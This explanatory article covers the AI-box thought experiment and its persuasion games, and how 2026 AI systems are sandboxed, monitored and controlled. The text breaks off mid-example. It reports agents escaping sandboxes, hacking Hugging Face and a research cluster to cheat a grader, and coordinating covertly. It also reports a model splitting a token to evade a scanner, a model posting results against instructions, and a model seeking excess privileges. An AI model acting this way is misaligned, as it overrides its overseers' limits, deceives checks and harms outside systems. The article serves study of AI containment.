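# The boxed-AI scenario, real deployment, and how an operator can resist persuasion by a capable model

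## What is the boxed-AI scenario, and what did the AI-box games show?

The boxed-AI scenario is a thought experiment about containing an artificial intelligence that might be dangerous. Engineers have built a very capable AI that they do not yet trust, so they run it on sealed hardware with no network connection and no machinery to control. It can reach the outside world only by exchanging text with a person, called the gatekeeper, who has the authority to release it. Release could mean connecting the machine to the internet or copying the AI to an ordinary computer. The AI tries to get out, and the question is whether the gatekeeper can keep refusing.

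Closing the text channel would stop the AI from persuading anyone to release it, but would also make it useless, because someone has to read its output to benefit from it. Discussions of the scenario usually assume that the hardware is secure and debate whether the person reading the output could be persuaded.

### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists worked on the engineering half of the problem first. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to its owner. Lampson thought total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, was "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The program could write to a file that its owner reads later, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services.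 It could also vary its load on the machine, so that a second program could decode a message from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called channels of this last kind covert channels, meaning that nobody intended them for communication. His remedy was to let the customer dictate what goes into every such channel or, more easily, to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

In Lampson's note, the person receiving the data is an accomplice who already wants it, so no one has to be persuaded. In a short 2002 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, located the weak point in the AI's programmers instead. One speaker proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its original programmers. The other replies that this might contain an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" one, well beyond human ability, would convince the programmers to let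 it out, and adds that "Humans are not secure." The strong form of the claim is that such a mind could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the same difficulty in terms of a "leakproof" singularity, where the singularity is a runaway growth in machine intelligence. The AI would live in a simulated world from which nothing gets out. Chalmers judged this ideal impossible, or at least pointless, because watching the simulation already lets information out. An AI that knows it is being watched can also offer its observers a great deal, such as cures for diseases or a way to save people who will otherwise die this month. A serious attempt would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, which rules out conversation and any human texts from which the AI could learn psychology. He still recommended simulated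 worlds for early, weaker systems, as an imperfect measure that is better than none.

A less drastic proposal is to let the AI act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed this design, which they called an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box* and found considerable difficulties even with this restriction. Some designs also restrict the form of the answers.

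### Some terms

Arguments about the scenario tend to confuse persuasion, manipulation and deception. *Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by sound reasons or not. A doctor who talks a hesitant patient into a vaccination has persuaded them. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, as when a caller uses a widower's loneliness to get a loan from him. *Deception* is leading someone to believe something false, with or without a lie. A seller who truthfully says a car had one previous owner but leaves out the crash deceives the buyer. Honest persuasion is a problem for anyone designing a box, because a gatekeeper who gives in to good reasons has not obviously made a mistake.

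An *operator* is a person or organisation that runs a model (the trained AI system itself) and can change what it can reach or do. For example, a hospital that installs a scheduling assistant and decides which records it can open is an operator. An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as booking a trip by searching for flights, filling in forms and emailing the receipt. A *sandbox* is a restricted computing environment in which a model can run programs, with or without network access, such as a disposable virtual machine where a coding model tries out its code. The thought experiment uses a *strict box*, which is much more restrictive than most sandboxes because the model has no network access or tools and can only exchange text with approved people.

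### How the games work

People kept telling Yudkowsky that they could always just say no. He offered to play it out. He would type as the AI, the sceptic would be the gatekeeper, and he would pay the sceptic a small sum if he was still in the box at the end. The two games of 2002 ran on only two agreed conditions, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second one. He reported that he had kept to the AI player's half of them voluntarily in both games, and wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half in time. A game under the full rules goes like this:

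1. The players announce the game and the stake in public, then meet in a private text channel.
2. They talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to stay engaged but may resist by any means, including illogic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
3. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the fiction. Real bribes and real threats are out.
4. The AI player decides how the fictional world turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can hand one over and both treat it as genuine. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the week passes in one sentence.
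5. The gatekeeper decides alone, with no committee and no consulting of friends.
6. Only a knowing, voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not, and neither does talking the gatekeeper into accepting a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could plainly use to escape.
7. The AI player cannot lose before the time is up, and may play on for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.
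8. Afterwards both players reveal the outcome and nothing else, unless both consent.

Yudkowsky kept the winning argument secret because readers who saw it would say that it could never have worked on them, and he wanted to deny them that comfort. The secrecy also makes the results very hard to assess.

### What happened

Yudkowsky got out both times in 2002. Nathan Russell released him in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean released him in July, with $20 at stake. McFadzean knew about the first result but said before his game that he could not imagine what even a transhuman AI might say to move him. Yudkowsky later said that he then played three more games against people who offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, for a total of three releases in five games. He said he stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started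 to lose. He has disclosed only that his method involved no clever trick.

The fullest record by anyone playing the AI comes from Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong. His first game, in January 2013, ran for five hours and about 14,000 words. He had planned for many hours and had asked acquaintances about the personality of his gatekeeper, a fellow member called MixedNuts. Tuxedage lost, but MixedNuts, who had put the AI's chances at 3 percent, said afterwards that he would probably have given in if they had not played over text chat.

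In September that year, Tuxedage reported two more games. In one he was the gatekeeper, and after 80 minutes he talked the AI player into conceding. In the other he played the AI against SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as gatekeeper and stood to lose $40. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and answer what the AI player wrote and do nothing else during the game. He prepared a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, including emotional blackmail and pleading, and estimated he had time for seven or eight. He delivered them fast so that SoundLogic could not think them through, and SoundLogic let him out. MixedNuts read the log and confirmed that Tuxedage had kept to the rules. In the discussion under Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, someone later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision to release the AI. SoundLogic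 answered that, after a fair bit of thought, he did not.

Tuxedage received many challenges and accepted the two highest bidders, at $300 to play and a further $750 if he won. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, he describes losing both games as the AI player. The first gatekeeper, Alexei, had insisted on controlling the facts of the fictional world, so if Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people would die for every day of delay, Alexei could reply that nobody dies in this world. Alexei later thought he would have lost under the ordinary rules. The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, had studied Tuxedage's published advice, guessed his techniques in advance and misled him for half the game. Both gatekeepers reported coming close to giving in.

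Tuxedage then announced another win, over a player called DEA7TH, but did not write it up because he thought he had already given away too much. He counts three wins and three losses for 2013. The games he described include two wins as the AI and three losses, so the third win is either his game as gatekeeper or one he never wrote up.

Other people have also played the AI, and one lost after two hours and twenty minutes to a gatekeeper who acted like a bureaucrat, calling a test illegal, offering to check with a colleague and asking for clarification. During the game, the gatekeeper gave the AI access to the databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and let it release nanobots into the atmosphere. Under rule 6, none of this counts as an escape, though almost any of it would outside the game.

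The most instructive loss by a gatekeeper may be the one described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* (2024). Its author, Datawitch, was certain of winning but let the AI out after about four hours. A housemate, Ra, played the AI, typing from another room. They played for no money and did not announce the game on the forum beforehand. Datawitch had reasoned that even a flawless argument could do no harm, since the rules allow a gatekeeper to ignore it. After losing, Datawitch believed that other people could probably do what Ra had done.

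### What the games are evidence for

Yudkowsky's opponents believed that nothing anyone typed could make them open the box once they had made up their minds. A single counterexample disproves that claim, and the games supply several. Although Alexei won, he rightly warned that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are. The players' forecasts support him, since their confidence was a poor guide to the results and they both underestimated and overestimated Tuxedage's chances. SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 1 percent chance, raised it to 10 on hearing about his earlier games, and lost. Tuxedage gave himself a 90 percent chance against Alexei and 85 against the anonymous player, and lost both games.

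That holds only if the reports are honest, which outsiders can't check because of the secrecy. A commenter on Datawitch's report pointed out that a gatekeeper might have agreed only to *announce* a release, perhaps hoping people would take AI risk more seriously. Third parties read some of Tuxedage's logs, which helps a little, but they were players from the same small forum. Outright collusion seems unlikely as a general explanation, because Yudkowsky and Tuxedage would have had little reason to risk games for large stakes and publish their defeats if their earlier wins were staged.

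A harder objection is that every gatekeeper knew there was no AI. Letting Yudkowsky out cost Russell ten dollars and endangered nobody. A gatekeeper might give way out of curiosity, or because the argument deserved a prize, but never connect a real machine to the internet. The stakes do seem to have mattered. The AI player won one of the five games played for hundreds or thousands of dollars, and the gatekeeper in that game later wrote that they had intended to be indifferent to the money because they were interested in the methods. But five games is a tiny sample, and the money was an imperfect incentive, since Tuxedage's winnings would have gone to a research charity that Alexei supported anyway. After Datawitch's report, one reader offered to play gatekeeper at $10,000 against $1,000 and predicted that nobody would accept.

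These games don't establish a success rate. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together described ten games that they played as the AI, five of which ended in release. Even if those ten were a random sample of a larger population of games, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 81 percent, and they are nothing like a random sample. Both men were unusually determined. The gatekeepers were volunteers from a community that already worried about AI, and some paid to play. Nobody knows how many games went unreported, and gatekeepers who win have little to write about. At least one reader of Datawitch's report had won "predictably" and suspected that such wins are seldom published. If 40 such wins went unreported, the total would be five releases in fifty games. Tuxedage, who called luck a huge factor, knew of four or five games with public logs, and the gatekeeper won all of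 them. AI players may do worse than the secret games suggest, or people may just be publishing their half-hearted attempts, since most of the public logs struck him as half-hearted.

The games do not establish a lower bound on what a real AI could do, and nobody claims they establish an upper bound. Many people argue that if a human can persuade a gatekeeper in an evening, a superhuman AI certainly could. Datawitch makes a version of this argument, adding that a real gatekeeper would face the AI for eight hours a day. The argument has some weight, but it assumes that gatekeepers resist at least as hard in the game as they would in life, which the low stakes make doubtful. Human players may also know things about the gatekeeper that a boxed AI would not. Tuxedage researched his opponents through their friends, and Ra lived with Datawitch, whereas an AI in a strict box would know only what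 its builders had let in. Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", and at least one gatekeeper who released the AI player still advocated boxes afterward.

The rules also deny the gatekeeper protections that almost any organisation would have. The gatekeeper has no colleague to consult, a week's delay passes instantly in the game, and the AI player reports the result of every test. These conditions suited the dispute Yudkowsky wanted to settle, which was about one resolute person at one terminal. He suggested variants for others to try, including a committee whose members must all agree before the AI is released, but none of the games described here used a committee.

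## Are real AI systems ever kept in a strict box?

Hardly anyone in 2026 builds the strict box that players of the AI-box games take for granted. Most AI systems can search the web, run programs or act in other software, and even the most isolated frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) have tools. The nearest thing to a strict box is probably OpenAI's training environment, where frontier models have practised on a stored copy of the web since October 2026. Those models can still run code, and no gatekeeper talks to them over a text channel and decides whether to release them. The models that do talk to people usually have some connection to the outside world.

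### Connection in five settings

How much a model can reach depends largely on its stage of development, and containment is mainly used before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company keeps models in sandboxes during research. Once its staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, and monitors it closely. After release, the company focuses on preventing misuse and misalignment at scale.

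Released products have the most connections. A chat assistant searches the web and reads the files that its users upload, and an agent may have access to someone's mailbox or the right to change a company's code. Any member of the public who uses one can give it more access to their own affairs by linking another account or approving another action. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company surrounds its released models with standing instructions, automatic review of their actions, classifiers that look for unsafe behaviour, and a harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools. On a set of hacking tasks, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure around it could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. So the most connected setting isn't necessarily the most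 dangerous, because it may also have the most controls on the model's behaviour.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the staff of the company that built it, often before release. To help staff with real work, the model may get access to sensitive systems and internal or external networks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had for this reason concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model in internal use that would pursue a goal for a very long time. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often looked for ways to act outside it, in one case during a test of how few steps it needed to train a small language model. OpenAI paused access to the model.

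Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, vary the most. Some run without internet access. In others the testers provide it, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did in its cyber tests until August 2026. Chalmers wanted to stop information from leaking in to a boxed AI, but testers can struggle to control what a model learns about them. In April 2026, AISI published a study in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Although AISI had taken some precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators was, and when some of AISI's research had taken place.

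In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A grading program can score the attempts, so there may be no person in the conversation. When a task involves tools, the model's code runs in a sandbox. Many of the sandboxes in OpenAI's training runs of May and June 2026 had no internet access and no approved way for agents to contact each other, although agents could install software from an internal service. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI went further in October and replaced the live web with a stored version.

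Downloadable models are a separate case because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can build a strict box around one copy by turning off a laptop's wireless connection and using the model in a plain chat window. This contains very little, because other people can run the same model with whatever access they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. These models are also fairly capable. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays that small, a company that isolates its newest model will delay the spread of similar capabilities by only months.

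| Setting | Network access | Tools | Who talks to the model | Who can widen its access | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public products and agents | Often the live internet | Search, code, browser, linked accounts | Anyone who uses the product | Users, operators and the developer | ChatGPT |
| Internal deployment | Internal networks, sometimes the internet | Code tools and company systems | The developer's staff | Staff who run the model and its infrastructure | The persistent model that OpenAI described in July |
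| Evaluation | Anything from none to the live internet | Whatever the test calls for | Testers and test software | Test designers and infrastructure staff | AISI's cyber tests |
| Training | At OpenAI since October, a stored copy of the web | Code and simulated browsing | Mostly grading programs, sometimes other agents | Research and infrastructure staff | OpenAI's offline environment |
| Downloadable models | Whatever the owner of the computer allows | Whatever the owner installs | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |

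### Why connection is the default

A model without tools can describe how to repair a broken program, but someone else has to make the repair, which is much of what customers pay for. An operator that takes the tools away gives up most of the product, as the engineers in the thought experiment would if they closed the text channel. OpenAI made a related point in an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The company accepted that air gaps (complete separation from other networks) can protect systems such as power plant controls. But it thought the term hid the compromises that "inherently connected systems like AI services" require, and preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline, away from untrusted networks.

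Research computers need outside connections too, even when the model on them does not. After OpenAI announced its offline training environment, a reader on the forum Hacker News asked why the company didn't unplug the network cable. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), relays OpenAI's explanation that the infrastructure still needs some outside connections to collect performance data, keep logs and check identities. For now, OpenAI cannot cut all of these connections. Lampson found a version of this problem in 1973, when he saw that a program's routine interactions with the rest of the computer could carry information out.

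Testers have their own reason to leave a connection open. AISI wanted to know the most that a model could do for an attacker. Real attackers have internet access, so AISI gave it to the agents too, and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block hacking requests. AISI described such choices as common practice in frontier evaluations. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a model that looks harmless without its tools may be dangerous with them. But it means that testers remove safeguards from the most capable models while asking them to attack computers.

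Training is also a reason to give a model web access, since a model that will browse for customers has to practise browsing. A stored copy of the web meets much of that need, but it is presumably less realistic, because stored pages go out of date and it's hard to reproduce every site that responds to what a visitor does.

### How models reached real systems during tests

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models under test had acted on outsiders' computers. Testers had connected some of these models to the internet, on purpose or by mistake, so those models had not escaped, though press coverage tended to describe all of the incidents as escapes.

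AISI had granted live access on purpose. In August it reported that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task, and in one case had pressured a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI separately reported that, in AISI's testing, its model GPT-5.6 Sol had, among other things, reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public, and had made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server setup didn't work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real outside system had used it. The model was trying to complete its exercise, but AISI had not approved these methods. Where testers grant live access, safety depends on the agent keeping to its task and on someone noticing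 quickly when it doesn't.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The testers' false description must be partly to blame, because a model that believes it is in an exercise can easily explain anything that looks real as part of the exercise.

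In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error the company had made to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story. OpenAI had announced new network controls a month earlier.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN (August 2026) covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026) covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Neither case is good evidence about the strength of sandboxes, because these confirmations don't establish whether the models had to break through anything to reach the internet.

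The clearest breach of a working boundary happened at OpenAI between May and July. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes and withheld internet access from many of them, but the sandboxes could still reach a shared internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and escaped through it. Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the service to leave each other notes and share what they had found.

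OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the service. Security staff removed exposed credentials, blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the service. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet and the message board.

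They then targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that got stuck searched for solutions elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full administrator control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover all this.

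The whole campaign was an attempt to cheat on a test. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but they had read that the grader also checked whether a solution used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the campaign gained them nothing. Although the agents were mainly trying to get a better score, a box designed to hold an AI seeking freedom would have faced the same attack from them.

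The model behind most of the activity was an internal research model, and OpenAI ran the evaluation without the controls that it puts around its public products. It also didn't run the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, although it already used them on many training runs and on most internal coding work. The activity therefore doesn't show that released models behave like this whenever they get the chance. Even without these safeguards, some agents that found the message board recognised what was going on and declined to take part.

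### What OpenAI and AISI changed

Until 2026, most safety work on frontier models focused on their release. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that this work should start earlier, because progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and risks now emerge during development. By then, AISI and OpenAI had both stopped some of their own work to rebuild the environments where they test models.

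Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, also had to wait for more secure environments.

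The company required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It designed the new network controls so that compromising a single sandbox or service would no longer give access to the internet or other internal networks, as it had in the summer. The company also quarantined the weights of the research model responsible.

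OpenAI also extended its monitoring, making it compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or evaluated with tools. OpenAI says simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and refer anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after a concern is detected, and software can do a lot in that time. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to cut back on it.

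After the configuration error in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 23 October it announced the offline environments for training and evaluation in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, but barred internet access for frontier training. Staff can therefore work with models that OpenAI would not allow on the internet during training.

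OpenAI had its own strongest models attack the boundaries of the new environment, which it did not present as escape-proof. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the physical one), reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it resumed training with stronger defences. Finding such weaknesses in an exercise is much better than finding them in an incident, but the exercise also showed that a capable model can find weaknesses in a system that security engineers had just hardened.

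AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the August incident and set itself three conditions for resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI met all three by tightening its controls on internet access, starting to monitor evaluations live, and reconsidering the design of both the evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security, helped with the work, which also covered how AISI makes decisions about risk during a test.

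AISI described this as a first phase and said that it could resume most of its evaluation activity, which implies that some had to wait. AISI had opened the connection because attackers have one. Even after the engineering is finished, the tests may underestimate what a model makes possible if the tighter controls take away tools that a real attacker would use.

On 12 November, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments* for organisations that give models code execution, credentials or network access, or that turn off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The agency tells them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool and permission, to issue credentials that expire soon and that staff can revoke quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them against relying solely on prompts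 or on a model's built-in safeguards. The AISI and Anthropic cases support that warning, since in both the model had a connection and the testers were counting on it to behave. The guidance does not cover agents in everyday use, such as one with access to a business's email.

Testers and developers also have to protect the weights. A model would be permanently out of the box if it copied its own weights to an outside computer or if a thief took them. Lampson's fallback of accepting some leakage and limiting the amount suits this problem unusually well, because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, copying them out would take under three hours. A cap of one megabyte a second would stretch that to more than eleven days, during which someone might notice. The same cap would not protect a password or the answer to a test, because either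 fits in a few bytes. It would also do little to stop a model from attacking another computer, which may take only a short stream of commands. OpenAI said in August that it was "further controlling access to model weights", but gave no figure for how much data may leave the systems that hold them.

### Is a sandbox enough?

The cryptographer Matthew Green took up this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026). He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and the events he recounts lend support to both optimists and pessimists.

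Optimists can point out that much of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary carelessness. Green notes that an internal team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. The security team acted only when the service crashed, then rebuilt it without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. A company can correct all of these failings without new science, and a more carefully run sandbox might have held.

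But nobody else knew about several of the flaws the agents used, so patching promptly would not have removed them. The excursions also continued after OpenAI tightened its security. Green says that in the September case, an agent got out to consult a chatbot on a remote computer. He suspects that the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

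The number of attempts is another reason for pessimism. A gatekeeper in the thought experiment faces one AI, whereas a developer may run a model an enormous number of times. In an invented example, each run in a very good sandbox has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 gets out is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. For 50,000 runs it is over 99 percent. The runs at OpenAI weren't independent, because once one agent had found a way out, others could read about it on the message board.

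A second barrier helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. In the same example, two independent barriers that each let through one run in 10,000 would together let through one in 100 million. OpenAI's sandboxes lacked that independence in the summer because many of them relied on the same software service, so a flaw in the service affected every sandbox that used it. The company's later rule that no single compromise should give access to the internet is an attempt to restore that independence.

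An imperfect sandbox can also be useful, because if an agent needs days to escape, people have that time to catch it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors already knowing how this incident unfolded. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the agents continued for another seven weeks after OpenAI staff first saw the message board in late May.

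## Which assumptions of the scenario hold in practice?

The boxed-AI scenario rests on seven assumptions. The AI starts with no access, has one channel to the outside, and can only talk. One person decides whether to release it, and release is a single act that nobody can undo. That person knows the AI wants to get out and loses nothing by refusing. Nearly all of these assumptions are false for most systems in use in 2026, so a safeguard designed for a gatekeeper at a terminal may offer little protection in an office where an agent already has a login.

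### Access and channels

Most AI systems have some access from the start, so only certain test and training environments come close to the first assumption, that the AI begins with none. In the scenario, the AI stays in the box if the gatekeeper does nothing, whereas a deployed agent keeps all the access it has ever been given until someone removes it. That person has to notice that the agent no longer needs the access, and removing it may break a process that depends on it.

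Deployed AI systems are also rarely limited to a single text channel. An agent may email staff, leave comments in code and write reports that people don't think of as messages from an AI. Someone who refuses a request in a chat window may see it again a week later as a recommendation in a report, so guarding the conversation isn't enough. If an agent reads email or web pages, an outside attacker can also plant instructions there for it to follow, a technique called prompt injection, whereas in the thought experiment only the AI is trying to open the box.

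### Who decides, and can they take it back?

Yudkowsky gave his gatekeeper both the physical ability to release the AI and the authority to do so. He accepted that a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone if security were lax enough, but he left that possibility out of the game. In a company, ability and authority often belong to different people. A junior engineer may be able to change a firewall setting that only the head of security is allowed to approve, and an agent that can write to both needs to convince only one. Yudkowsky suggested a variant closer to this situation, in which several gatekeepers can each release the AI but are allowed to do so only together, and the AI can talk to any of them in secret.

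Often no person decides whether an agent may take a given action. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents carry out sequences of actions across several systems "while no single human explicitly approves each step". In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The user gets involved if Claude asks directly, or if the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The first gatekeeper is therefore a program, which an agent might be able to fool but cannot wear down or flatter as the AI-box players tried to do with each other.

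Sometimes the hesitant party is another AI. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that the code it wanted to run on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. OpenAI reports that a second agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

Operators can usually reverse a decision to give a model access. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in internal use, the company paused it, added safeguards and later restored limited access. But people can't always undo what a model did in the meantime. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model was told to post one experiment's results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them there.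 OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited it.

Few actions are permanent in this way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million actions that customers' agents had taken through the company's public interface, and judged 0.8 percent of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. An operator who can revoke access doesn't need to be right every time, which is an advantage over the gatekeeper in the thought experiment. But being able to revoke access also makes it easier to grant, and revoking it may not undo the damage.

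### Motives and the cost of refusing

A gatekeeper in the scenario knows that the AI wants to get out and can treat everything it writes as part of the attempt. An operator seldom has that warning. Agents regularly ask for access they need for their work. Anthropic sampled 500,000 occasions on which Claude Code stopped by itself and found that 12 percent were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access. If nearly all such requests are innocent, an operator can infer almost nothing about the agent's intentions from the request alone.

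An operator can still compare what the agent asks for with what the task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. The check could make that decision without working out whether Claude was careless or trying to gain power, and so could a human reviewer.

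In an AI-box game, the person playing the gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing and even collects the stake for holding out, though within the fiction a refusal may deprive the world of a cure for cancer. In a workplace, a refusal immediately stops the task until someone finds another way to do it. Anthropic says that customers on its team and enterprise plans who adopted the automated check submit about 25 percent more code changes. Some of that difference may be because busier teams adopted it sooner, but few managers would ignore even half that gain.

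Keeping an agent in a sandbox also takes time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An operator who refuses to loosen the sandbox may therefore be under pressure to meet a deadline or make a colleague's work easier, even if the model has made no argument. A serious procedure has to make refusing easy, for instance by giving staff a safer way to finish the same task.

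### An AI that can only talk

Agents can act, so a refusal doesn't necessarily stop them. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. People who deploy such agents need a technical means of enforcing a refusal and a way to find out when an agent has gone around it.

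Even an AI that can only talk has effects beyond the conversation. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that an oracle's advice can change the outcome it was supposed to inform. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, imagines an AI that may speak only to a woman called Alice, who is supposed to build new technology from its instructions. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand. The AI will in effect act through her without her ever deciding to release it, and she may believe throughout that it is still in the box.

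### How access grows without a release

In the scenario, the gatekeeper faces one enormous decision, whether to let the AI out. Real operators mostly grant access in advance, when they set a system up, or widen it in small steps for good business reasons, so nobody has to make that decision all at once.

Suppose a food wholesaler installs an AI assistant in its accounts department. In January, the finance manager lets it read the accounts mailbox and the supplier records so that staff can ask whether an invoice has been paid. The most likely harm is a wrong answer, which a clerk can check.

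By March, the assistant has proved good at spotting errors in the records, and the clerks spend an hour a day typing in its corrections. The manager gives it write access. The supplier records include bank details, but a clerk still has to start every payment.

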